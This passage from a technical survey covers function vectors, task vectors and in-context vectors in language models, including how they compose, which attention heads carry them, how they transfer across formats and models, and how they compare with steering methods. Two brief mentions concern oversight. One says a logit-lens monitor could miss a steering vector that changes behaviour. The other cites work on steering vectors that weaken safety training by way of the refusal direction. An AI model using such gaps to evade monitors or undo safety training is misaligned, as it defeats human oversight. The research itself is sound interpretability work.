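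*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the same mismatch between what a vector does and what the lens shows. Its "function vectors", however, are the average state over prompts with demonstrations minus the average over zero-shot prompts, with no selection of heads. The paper identifies this as the formula of contrastive activation addition, a behavioural-steering method, so the name "function vector" now also covers vectors produced by this steering method.

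### Adding function vectors together

If function vectors represent tasks, arithmetic on them might produce new tasks, much as arithmetic on word vectors produces "queen". Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task is to copy the first item, another to copy the last, and a third to give the capital of the first. They combined the three vectors to make a fourth, which should give the capital of the last item, "Paris":

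v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

They compared the sum with a function vector extracted directly from demonstrations of the fourth task, and with the demonstrations themselves. These scores count every query, including those the model gets wrong with demonstrations.

| Task on the last item | GPT-J: ten demonstrations | GPT-J: direct vector | GPT-J: sum | Llama 2 70B: ten demonstrations | Llama 2 70B: direct vector | Llama 2 70B: sum |
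|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Maker of a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

In GPT-J, the sum does nearly twice as well as ten demonstrations on capitals, but it almost always fails on French. The direct French vector also does poorly, at 0.16, which means much of the failure isn't due to addition.

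In the largest Llama 2, the sum matched or beat the direct vector on all eight tasks that Todd and colleagues tried, by at most 0.08. Addition works well in that model, and the French task fails because no function vector for it works, however the researcher obtains it. The smaller models are less consistent. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the direct vector for capitals scored 0.73 and the sum only 0.37.

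Todd and colleagues suggest that composition works when one mechanism selects an item and a separate one transforms it. The list tasks fit this description by design, and the results don't show whether composition also works for tasks that split less cleanly into these two steps.

### How each demonstration contributes

A function vector is an average over many prompts, so it cannot show how the demonstrations in one prompt combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, dropped the averaging over prompts and summed the chosen heads' outputs for a single prompt. They then blocked the last token's attention to everything except the query and demonstration number i. The heads' output under this restriction is a sub-vector vᵢ, and the question was whether

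v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

with one set of weights w for all prompts of a task.

This is partly true by construction, because a head's output is a weighted sum of information from the tokens it attends to. But those weights depend on the whole prompt and change when the other demonstrations are hidden, so a sum with fixed weights could have been a poor approximation. In Gemma 2 2B, with three to ten demonstrations, the average cosine similarity between the real vector and the sum was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Injecting the sum into zero-shot prompts recovered most of the real vector's effect.

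The control experiments make the similarity less impressive. When Wang and colleagues used sub-vectors from other prompts for the same task, the similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85. Most of the similarity therefore comes from what all demonstrations of a task have in common, and a smaller part comes from the specific demonstrations in the prompt. When they scrambled the sub-vectors' entries, the similarity fell to about zero.

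Dong and colleagues proposed a weighted sum for task vectors that blends inputs and outputs, such as "France" and "Paris". In Wang and colleagues' version, each term already represents the task, so adding terms strengthens the signal instead of blurring it.

The demonstrations have unequal weights in the sum. Wang and colleagues mixed clear demonstrations of the past tense, such as "make, made", with ambiguous ones such as "let, let", which could equally be examples of copying. In prompts with three clear demonstrations out of ten, the clear ones received 61% of the heads' attention to demonstrations with normal attention, and 32% when the demonstrations could not exchange information. In prompts with five demonstrations, the ambiguous one at the end had a weight of about zero with normal attention, but the largest weight, 0.35, when the demonstrations could not exchange information.

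Context could improve the vector in two ways. Attention heads use "queries" and "keys" to decide how much each token counts, and "values" to determine what information they copy from it. Wang and colleagues recorded both sets of activations with and without communication between demonstrations and tried all four combinations. If F(a, b) is the accuracy of the resulting vector, with a = 1 for queries and keys from the normal run and b = 1 for values from the normal run, the contribution of queries and keys is

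φ = ½[F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½[F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

The contribution of the queries and keys is the average gain from switching them to the normal run, over both settings of the values. The contribution of the values is calculated the same way, with the roles swapped. Across six models and 180 set-ups with ambiguous demonstrations, the queries and keys added at least 0.05 to accuracy in 146 cases, and the values did so in 56. So context helps mainly by directing attention to the clearer demonstrations. In 48 of the 90 set-ups without ambiguity, context made no appreciable contribution through either the queries and keys or the values.

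In most of the ambiguous tasks, the other demonstrations influenced this choice more than the query did. Simple theoretical models of in-context learning often assume instead that attention favours demonstrations similar to the query. This evidence, like nearly all the work on function vectors, comes from short word tasks.

### Faster selection and distributed injection

Measuring the CIE is slow because it takes a separate run for every head on every prompt. Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, replaced it with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through the layers, dividing the score of the model's answer among the components that produced it. One forward and one backward pass give a score for every head. On a single graphics card, the method processed 1,308 prompts a minute with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.63 for the CIE.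 Across three models, it was about 500 times faster on average.

Pham and colleagues extracted their vectors from written instructions, such as a request for a word's opposite, rather than from demonstrations. In all three models, heads selected by relevance gave higher zero-shot accuracy than heads selected by AIE, by up to 0.194. Accuracy improved most on capitalisation and translation, since the AIE heads barely worked on those tasks.

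The comparison is limited because Pham and colleagues' method used information that the AIE did not. They marked by hand the words that define the task in each instruction, and scored heads by the relevance that reaches those words. Their method's advantage also disappeared when they chose a separate set of heads for each task. The CIE therefore seems able to find good heads for translation, but averaging over dozens of tasks may lower their ranking.

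Their other change was to add each head's average output at that head's own layer, which removes the need to choose one layer for the whole sum. This distributed injection raised accuracy by up to 0.156. Todd and colleagues had tried nearly the same thing with GPT-J and found it about as good as a single injection, better for past tenses and worse for French. The two studies used different models, prompts and ways of selecting heads, so it is unclear which difference explains the larger gain.

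Pham and colleagues also examined the 41 antonyms that their best method got wrong in one test. In 26 cases, the output was either a synonym of the expected answer, such as "bad" for "evil", or a prefix, such as "un", that could begin a correct answer. Scoring by a single correct token may therefore understate how well function vectors work, at least for antonyms.

### Function vector heads and induction heads

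An older account credits in-context learning to induction heads. When a token A appears for the second time, an induction head attends to the token B that followed A the first time, which makes the model more likely to predict B next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues found that three of the ten heads they used for function vectors also behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens, while several others did not.

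Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They scored every head on both measures and took the top 2% on each. The two sets did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still correlated. In most models, a typical function vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

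This correlation had confounded earlier experiments. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average over all the tasks. Disabling the top induction heads reduced accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations. But when they spared the induction heads that were also top function vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell no more than when they disabled random heads. Disabling function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop, and the gap between the two effects grew with the size of the model. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

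The test somewhat favours function vector heads, because they are chosen by how much they help the model answer prompts with demonstrations. Induction heads are chosen by their attention to random tokens, which is less directly related to what the test measures. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by choosing heads on 26 tasks and measuring the damage on 19 others, so the result doesn't simply reflect how they chose the heads.

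Much of the disagreement with the 2022 paper comes from the definition of in-context learning. That paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two findings could both be correct if models use induction to follow a long text and function vector heads to pick up a task from examples.

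Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven of the models through training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Accuracy on prompts with demonstrations began to rise with the induction heads, well before the function vector heads were strong, so something other than function vector heads must support the early improvement. Many function vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, but no head changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

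Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why the induction scores of some function vector heads fall during training. These heads may learn induction first, then drop it once they learn the more effective function vector mechanism. Or they may perform both functions at once, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first explanation because function vector heads with low induction scores are important by themselves. But it doesn't account for the function vector heads that never had high induction scores. A more direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and check whether function vector heads still form.

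## How far function vectors carry over to new formats, wordings and models

Todd and colleagues wanted a vector that represents the task itself, and theirs still worked in prompts with a different layout and in ordinary sentences. If it does represent the task, the antonym vector should be much the same whether the prompt contains examples, an instruction or four options to choose from. Most models that can produce antonyms should also have such a vector. Later studies tested these predictions, and most hold only in part.

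### Instructions instead of examples

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions without demonstrations, such as "Reverse the semantic meaning" for the antonym task. They used about 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks and 12 models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote around 200 short and 200 longer instructions for each task, and the researchers kept the five that worked best.

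Choosing the heads requires a corrupted prompt. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with text of similar length and probability: random tokens, a fragment of Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They scored each head by its causal indirect effect on these prompts, then followed Todd and colleagues' method, using the top 20 heads and the usual layer.

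The instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The four models that Davidson and colleagues studied most closely scored 71–85% with the instructions themselves in the prompt, so the vectors recover a good part of an instruction's benefit. The vectors worked better in post-trained models, which are further trained to follow instructions and give preferred answers. They did poorly in shuffled-label prompts, where vectors from demonstrations do well.

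The two kinds of vector come mostly from different heads. They shared 7 of their top 20 heads in each of the two 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in each of the two 8-billion-parameter ones. This overlap is small but above chance, since two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average. Some of the difference may come from how the prompts were spoiled. A prompt with shuffled labels still shows what sort of answer to give, while random text doesn't, so the instruction method may also pick out heads that supply this more basic information.

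Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, with heads chosen on one kind of prompt and average outputs recorded on the other. Both mixtures did worse than the matched vectors, but the loss was usually smaller with instruction heads and demonstration outputs. The causal scores for the post-trained 8-billion-weight Llama show the same asymmetry:

| Heads chosen with | Causal indirect effect on demonstration prompts | Causal indirect effect on instruction prompts |
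|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

Instruction heads help somewhat with demonstrations, but demonstration heads help little with instructions. The highest score in the table is for demonstrations with their own heads, which suggests that the model relies on fewer heads for demonstrations than for instructions.

Adding both vectors worked better than adding either alone in three of the four main models, as expected if the two carry different information. The exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the standard layer was a poor choice. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention. The choice of heads is therefore better evidence for two mechanisms.

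One result does suggest a shared code, at least between versions of the same model. Davidson and colleagues added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. Three base models came close to the accuracy of their post-trained versions, but the Llama 3.2 models gained little or got slightly worse. The later layers of some base models can apparently use a vector that those models produce only weakly when given an instruction.

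### Multiple choice and other languages

Instructions and demonstrations have little text in common, which may be why they engage different heads. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson made a smaller change by keeping the demonstrations and varying only their format. They presented each of seven relations, including antonyms, plurals and cause and effect, as English word pairs, as French or Spanish word pairs, and as English multiple-choice questions. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

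For the same relation, the function vectors from word pairs and from multiple-choice questions were nearly orthogonal. Vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in the largest Llama, even across different relations. The format therefore affects the vector's direction more than the task does, including when the multiple-choice answer is a word instead of a letter.

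Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that represent the relation whatever the format. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of their 1,050 prompts and recorded the cosine similarities in a matrix R. A second matrix, C, contains 1 where two prompts show the same relation and 0 where they don't. The head's score is

ρ = the rank correlation between the entries of R and C

A high ρ means that the head's outputs for two prompts are most alike when the prompts share a relation, even if one is in French and the other is multiple choice. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the K heads with the highest ρ. A function vector differs only in that its heads are selected by their causal effect on the model's output.

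The two methods choose almost entirely different heads. In each of the four models, their top five lists shared no heads, and their top twenty lists shared between zero and four. Their top hundred lists shared between 6 and 39, roughly three to seven times as many as two random sets would, so the methods differ less clearly further down the rankings.

To compare the vectors, Opiełka and colleagues built prompts with conflicting demonstrations: three of one relation, then two of English-to-French translation, then a query. The models usually continued translating. The test was whether an added vector could make the model return to the first relation. For the query "salty", the largest Llama gave the first part of the French "salé" a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The antonym vectors changed this as follows:

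| Prompts used to extract the vector | Largest gains with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French word pairs | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from French prompts carried both the relation and the language, since "su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet". The one from multiple-choice prompts mainly carried the punctuation around the options. Across the seven relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors kept more of their effect when the formats differed. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts made French translations more likely by almost as much as those from French prompts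 did, so they seem to contain a general signal for a foreign language.

Concept vectors barely work in zero-shot prompts. They can strengthen a relation the prompt already shows but can't introduce one. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts made the model produce Spanish antonyms, so the language came from the prompt and the vector only strengthened the relation.

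The format effects may also look larger than they are because the experimenters multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs at normal strength. Transfer across formats looked better when Opiełka and colleagues patched single heads. Outputs recorded on multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in corrupted English word-pair prompts by up to 0.23 on average. Three of the five most effective heads were among the usual function vector heads, and none were concept vector heads. From English word pairs to multiple choice, the largest effect was only 0.02. So function vector heads do carry some usable information from one format to another, at least in one direction, even though the whole vector also carries information about the original format.

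Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations for the split. Concept vector heads might detect the relation and pass it on to function vector heads, which carry it out. This resembles the detection and execution features that Kharlapenko and colleagues found in Gemma. Alternatively, the concept vector heads might be a backup that normally has no effect on the answer. Patching did not pick out any concept vector heads, which fits the backup explanation somewhat better.

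The role of a function vector head can depend on the task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a group of heads that works against the correct answer on one rule task but supports it on antonyms. Averaging the indirect effect over many tasks would hide such a reversal.

### Negation and longer answers

Most function vector experiments use tasks with one-word inputs and outputs. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested whether the vectors also work for understanding negated sentences, using GPT-J and Qwen3 4B on sentences from online reviews. One task was to extract the negation word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". The other was to identify its scope, the part of the sentence that it affects, by copying out the scope, putting it in brackets or giving its last word, which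 is "often" in this example.

One experiment on negation used only sentences that the model handled correctly with ten demonstrations, then replaced the demonstrations with a function vector or a task vector. For the negation word, the vectors reproduced about 90% of GPT-J's correct answers and 80% of Qwen3's at the best layers. For its scope, they reproduced between 0 and 50%.

The result for the negation word is weak evidence that the vector represents negation. The only negation words in the sentences were "not", "no" and "n't", so a vector that just made these three more likely could score well. A simple baseline reached 64.7% on this task, slightly higher than either model's score with ten demonstrations.

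The failure on scope is more informative, but only for Qwen3. GPT-J found the scope's last word in 24.5% of sentences with ten demonstrations, so it may have guessed correctly on some of the sentences that passed the filter. Qwen3 copied the scope correctly 76% of the time, and the vectors still reproduced at most half of those answers. Task vectors did better than function vectors on scope. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest this is because a task vector overwrites what earlier layers have computed, while a function vector can only add to it.

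A single token position may also be unable to hold everything a longer answer requires. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), replacing the activations at one position never transferred the task, although a classifier could identify the task from activations with 100% accuracy. Replacing activations at several positions, about 30% of the way through the model, transferred it in 96% of cases. The paper proposes that function vectors avoid the problem because averaging over prompts captures information spread across positions. That can't explain why Hendel and colleagues' task vectors work, since each comes from a single prompt. The format of the output may matter more, because transfer in the paper's experiments depended on whether the two prompts had compatible numbers of tokens.

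### New wordings of the same question

Changing the wording is a milder test than changing the format. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Mohammed Suhail B. Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks. Those for antonyms included "The opposite of hot is", "antonym(hot) =" and "What is the antonym of hot?". Nadaf extracted a vector with each template and tested it on the other seven, which gave 56 ordered pairs per task for each model. The total was 4,032 pairs across all 12 tasks and six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B).

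Because Nadaf's vectors are plain mean differences, the results bear only indirectly on function vectors in Todd and colleagues' sense.

Accuracy fell little when the template changed. These are the averages for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task | Same template | Different template |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Country to capital | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |
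| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| Plurals | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Synonyms | 0.357 | 0.316 |

Whether the two templates shared a style also made little difference. On the same model, transfer averaged 0.424 within a style, such as from one question template to another, and 0.438 between styles.

The main weakness of this test is that every template identifies the task, as in "Antonym(hot) =", so the vector may only need to make the model answer promptly and in the right form. The models' accuracy before steering correlated strongly with their accuracy after steering (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model), which supports this suspicion. Adding the vector for plurals to the antonym templates would be a useful check. If antonym accuracy still rose, the vector would be supplying something more general than the task.

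The experiment does show that the vectors' geometry poorly predicts their behaviour. Once Nadaf took the task into account, the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in transfer. This weakens one of Opiełka and colleagues' arguments, because nearly orthogonal vectors could in principle still do the same job. The evidence that function vectors depend on format therefore has to come mainly from their effects, such as producing French words and brackets.

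### Steering where the logit lens finds no answer

Nadaf expected to find cases where the model had the answer internally but steering failed to bring it out. To look for them, Nadaf applied the logit lens to every layer of the unsteered model and checked whether the first token of the answer was among the top ten. Steering or reading counted as successful if it worked for more than 10% of the queries. The 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows:

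| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The expected cases turned up only three times, all in Mistral. Ten times, steering worked although the lens found nothing.

The lens can only detect information that is aligned with the model's output layer, so Nadaf also trained small two-layer networks to read the answer from the activations. Such a network might do well just by learning which answers are common, so Nadaf trained an identical control network on the same activations with the answers randomly reassigned. A case counted as readable only if the real network clearly beat the control, which it did in 5 of the 10 cases. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the lens found the answer 8% of the time, the trained network 91% and the control 35%.

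The other five cases remained unreadable. They included the colour of an object in three models. The trained network seemed to do very well on colour, but the control did at least as well, because there are so few colours that guessing the common ones is nearly enough to do well.

Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than the answers. Todd and colleagues reached a similar view by rebuilding their vectors from words. We would expect this of a vector that works for any query, since a single vector can't contain the capital of every country.

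The count of ten may be too high, however, because the two tests score answers differently. The steering test accepts the answer anywhere in the first five tokens, but the lens test looks only at the next token, so a model that starts with a line break or "the city of" would pass the steering test and fail the lens test. For capitals in the base Llama, steering reached 0.665 on average (Nadaf's headline comparison uses 0.880), while the lens peaked at 0.056, at the last layer, where it shows the model's own output. Even after steering, the highest lens reading was 0.078, although the model was now naming the right capital in most cases.

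Nadaf claims that the vectors work differently in different model families. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the logit-lens reading for object colours from 0.012 to 0.918, while in Llama and Gemma the readings for the unreadable tasks hardly moved. The families may well differ internally, but a difference in how they begin their answers could produce the same pattern. Either way, a monitor that relies on the logit lens could miss a vector that changes what the model does.

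### Up to 36 models

Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues tested a handful of models each. Da Silva and colleagues tried both kinds of vector on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. For each combination of model and task, they compared the best zero-shot accuracy with the vector to the accuracy with five demonstrations. The table gives the share of combinations in which the vector reached a given fraction of that accuracy:

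| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The search covered eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, so a model with 32 layers had about 2,000 possible settings. Da Silva and colleagues reported the best result for each combination, measured on only 50 word pairs. With so many settings, some of the best scores must be partly due to luck, so the scores in the second row are probably too high.

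They conclude that neither method generalises and call both extremely brittle. How bad the figures look depends on the threshold, and the vectors in the original papers would often have missed the 90% mark too. But a strict threshold is a less likely explanation for the first column, where function vectors with default settings failed to recover even half of the accuracy in most combinations. After the search, they still failed in about a quarter.

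Using too few heads was one reason for the failures. On country capitals, GPT-J came close to its best result with 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral 7B needed 128 of its 1,024 heads before the vector had any effect, and the vector kept improving up to 512. Translation from English into other languages also needed more heads than most tasks, usually 64 or 128. Todd and colleagues' finding that a few heads carry the task therefore holds for some models and tasks, and GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, is a favourable case.

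Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in their base versions, while task vectors worked worse. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models tested with at least 13 billion weights. Da Silva and colleagues found no other clear pattern linking performance to architectural features such as the number of layers and heads, the type of attention and the size of the vocabulary, so nobody can yet predict from a model's description whether a function vector will work in it.

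### What is left of the claim

Todd and colleagues' causal result holds in many models, at least for short word tasks, but the idea that the function vector represents the task itself needs correcting. Opiełka and colleagues propose replacing the single vector a(f) for each task f with a(f, φ), where φ is the format of the prompt. Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that φ should also cover whether the prompt uses examples or instructions. Da Silva and colleagues' results indicate that some models and tasks may have no vector that works well.

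A representation of the task that doesn't depend on the prompt could still exist, because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, their experiments can only show that one method failed to find it. Concept vectors come closest so far, but they can't start a task from a bare query, and Todd and colleagues were looking for a vector that can. For now, a function vector that works in one format or model needs to be retested in any other.

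## In-context vectors, and a direct comparison with function vectors

Most tests of function vectors use tasks with one right answer, such as naming a capital. The work that introduced in-context vectors used tasks with many acceptable answers, such as rewriting a toxic sentence politely. Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye, Lei Xing and James Zou proposed these vectors in November 2023, a month after the first papers on task vectors and function vectors.

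### From pairs of texts to one direction

The method starts from pairs of texts that differ in the respect the researcher wants to change, such as a toxic sentence and a polite version of it, or a negative and a positive review. The model reads each text separately, and the researcher records the state at the last token after every layer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute*, set out the calculation (their group includes all four inventors of the method). For pair number i, let

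dᵢ = h(wanted text) − h(unwanted text)

where h strings together the states from all layers. With m pairs, the in-context vector is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

(1/m) Σᵢ (v · dᵢ)²

This is the first principal direction of the differences, the one along which they are largest overall.

Because of the square, v and −v score equally well, so the calculation may return the direction from polite to toxic. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, corrects this by measuring how far the two sets of texts lie along v and reversing v if the unwanted texts lie further along it.

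A standard PCA routine can also miss the direction that the differences share, because it first subtracts the average from the data. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their shared part is (3, 0), and the formula above returns its direction, (1, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the routine returns (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the shared part. One of *EasySteer*'s variants avoids this by subtracting each pair's midpoint from the vectors of its two texts.

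While the model generates text, the researcher adds the in-context vector at every layer and token position, with an adjustable strength. Each layer receives its own part of the vector. The researcher then scales each hidden state back to its original length, so only the state's direction changes. Researchers normally add a function vector at just one layer and at the last token.

*Beyond Demonstrations* (2025) uses "in-context vector" more broadly, to include task vectors and function vectors. In *LIVE*, Peng, Hao and colleagues (2024) call the method described here "PCA In-Context Vector" to distinguish it from the others.

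### The aim of in-context learning and the procedure of steering

The pairs are demonstrations in the usual sense, with the toxic sentence as input and the polite one as output, and the vector replaces them in the prompt. The justification comes from how attention works. When a token attends to both the demonstrations D and the query q, a head's output is

μ·a(D) + (1 − μ)·a(q) = a(q) + μ[a(D) − a(q)]

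where a(D) and a(q) are the outputs it would give if the token attended only to D or only to q, and μ is the share of attention that goes to D. Peng and colleagues read this as a shift: the demonstrations move the output away from a(q), and a suitable vector could do the same without them. The real shift varies from token to token, since both μ and a(D) depend on the token that is attending. An in-context vector is the same everywhere.

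The procedure, however, is the same as in behavioural steering. Like activation addition with "Love" and "Hate", it subtracts activations on unwanted text from activations on wanted text, adds the result to the residual stream and lets the user set the strength. It does not search for the parts of the model that cause the behaviour. Contrastive activation addition differs mainly in averaging the differences instead of taking their principal direction, and the two methods give nearly the same result when the differences point in similar directions.

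### Style, reasoning and safer output

Later work on style has moved from broad attributes such as sentiment to the habits of individual writers, which a single direction may be too crude to capture. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) count in-context vectors among the methods that treat style as one attribute with a fixed strength. They computed separate vectors for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure, merged them, and chose a strength for each input. On Reddit and Twitter posts, their method came closer to the target author's style than two single-direction methods did, on all three style measures and with both models. They did not test in-context vectors, so an advantage over those is likely but not shown.

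Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, steered Qwen3 4B towards the style of individual scientists as it wrote abstracts. For each example, they subtracted the activations on a neutral abstract of the same paper to keep the topic out of the vector. They added the result only at layers 18 to 20 of 36, with a tuned strength. They also trained a network to predict steering vectors from three abstracts. Its vectors were nearly perpendicular to the first kind, yet the two kinds scored about the same, so an author's style may have no single direction in the model. But the test has limited ability to separate good vectors from poor ones, because the classifier used for scoring named the right author for 31.0% of abstracts written with no information about the author and for only 53.2% of genuine ones.

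Liu and colleagues applied the in-context vector recipe to reasoning. Their pairs contrast an instruction to solve a problem step by step with one to answer directly. They generated answers with the vector at 20 strengths and took the most common answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science questions was 56.0%, compared with 52.6% for a vote among the same number of ordinary answers. Using many strengths also avoids the need to find the right one for each question.

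For safer output, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, used in-context vectors as a baseline. These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions:

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 55.3% | 51.3% | 56.5% |
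| In-context vector | 55.2% | 53.6% | 54.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues' method | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

The in-context vector does about as well as demonstrations, as intended. Nguyen and colleagues' own method learns a vector for each attribute and a gate that decides how strongly to apply it at each token. They found that choosing the right tokens mattered, not just steering fewer of them, so adding the same vector at every token probably lowers accuracy somewhat.

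### The same tasks for both methods

The original papers on in-context vectors and function vectors used different tasks, so their results don't show how the two methods compare. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues tested both on the same tasks in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (November 2024). In their study, function vectors represent the bottom-up approach, which starts from small components, such as attention heads, and works towards the behaviour of the whole model. In-context vectors represent the top-down approach, which starts from high-level concepts and looks for them in the model's overall activity.

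The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" have no fixed meaning in the field. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) studies steering vectors that weaken a model's safety training, and it uses the terms for two remedies that don't involve attention heads. The top-down remedy removes the known direction for refusal from the vector, while the bottom-up remedy learns by optimisation which direction to remove.

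Brumley and colleagues mainly used Llama 2-Chat 7B. Four functional tasks had definite answers: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalising a word. The two behavioural tasks were detoxification, for which GPT-4 rewrote 1,057 toxic sentences, and sentiment, for which it shortened 1,000 one-star Yelp reviews and rewrote them as positive ones. The original method added "Paraphrase:" to each query, but Brumley and colleagues left it out so that only the vector would steer the model.

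They scored functional tasks by the first word of the answer, and behavioural tasks by the share of outputs that a classifier judged positive or safe. They also measured generation entropy, which falls when text is repetitive. The table gives results for three tasks, and its last column lists entropy without steering, with the function vector and with the in-context vector. The detoxification results are for the base version of Llama 2 7B.

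| Task | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector | Generation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% | 3.23, 3.26, 3.21 |
| Positive sentiment | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% | 3.52, 3.45, 2.37 |
| Detoxification | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% | 3.49, 3.06, 2.74 |

Function vectors outperformed in-context vectors on all four functional tasks in every setting, including prompts with shuffled labels and ordinary sentences. On both behavioural tasks, in-context vectors did better, and function vectors did worse than no steering. The function vector's detoxification results varied very widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

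The behavioural figures need a large qualification because they come from the pair format that damaged fluency most. Some steered outputs were little more than line breaks and a repeated "A:". Brumley and colleagues scored only outputs with an entropy above 2.0, and kept only in-context vectors for which at least 60% of the outputs passed, so the 86.5% excludes the least fluent text. In the worst case, about 52% of all outputs (0.60 × 86.5%) were both positive and fluent enough to score. That is still more than twice the rate without steering, so the ranking on sentiment does not change.

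The detoxification results are harder to interpret. With the in-context vector, a measure of how many different words the outputs contain fell from 83.2 to 47.4, and repetitive text can easily pass as safe because it seldom contains an insult.

### The format of the pairs

Brumley and colleagues first extracted in-context vectors from plain pairs, as the original method does. For capitalisation, the resulting vector scored 25.9%, slightly below no steering. They then put both texts of each pair into a question-and-answer format:

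- unwanted: the question "hot", answered with a few random words
- wanted: the question "hot", answered with "Hot"

This raised accuracy to 66.5%.

Plain pairs are in principle a poor fit for some functional tasks. With antonyms, the differences point in no consistent direction, for the same reason that word arithmetic fails on them. In the question format, both texts contain "hot" and differ in whether the answer is arbitrary or correct, which is closer to what a function vector captures.

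On the behavioural tasks, the question format produced the strong effects in the table but could destroy the model's fluency even at low strength. With plain pairs, fluency was much better but steering was somewhat weaker. Steering also became unreliable for sentiment, where two vectors from different reviews could have very different effects, even with the same number of pairs and the same strength.

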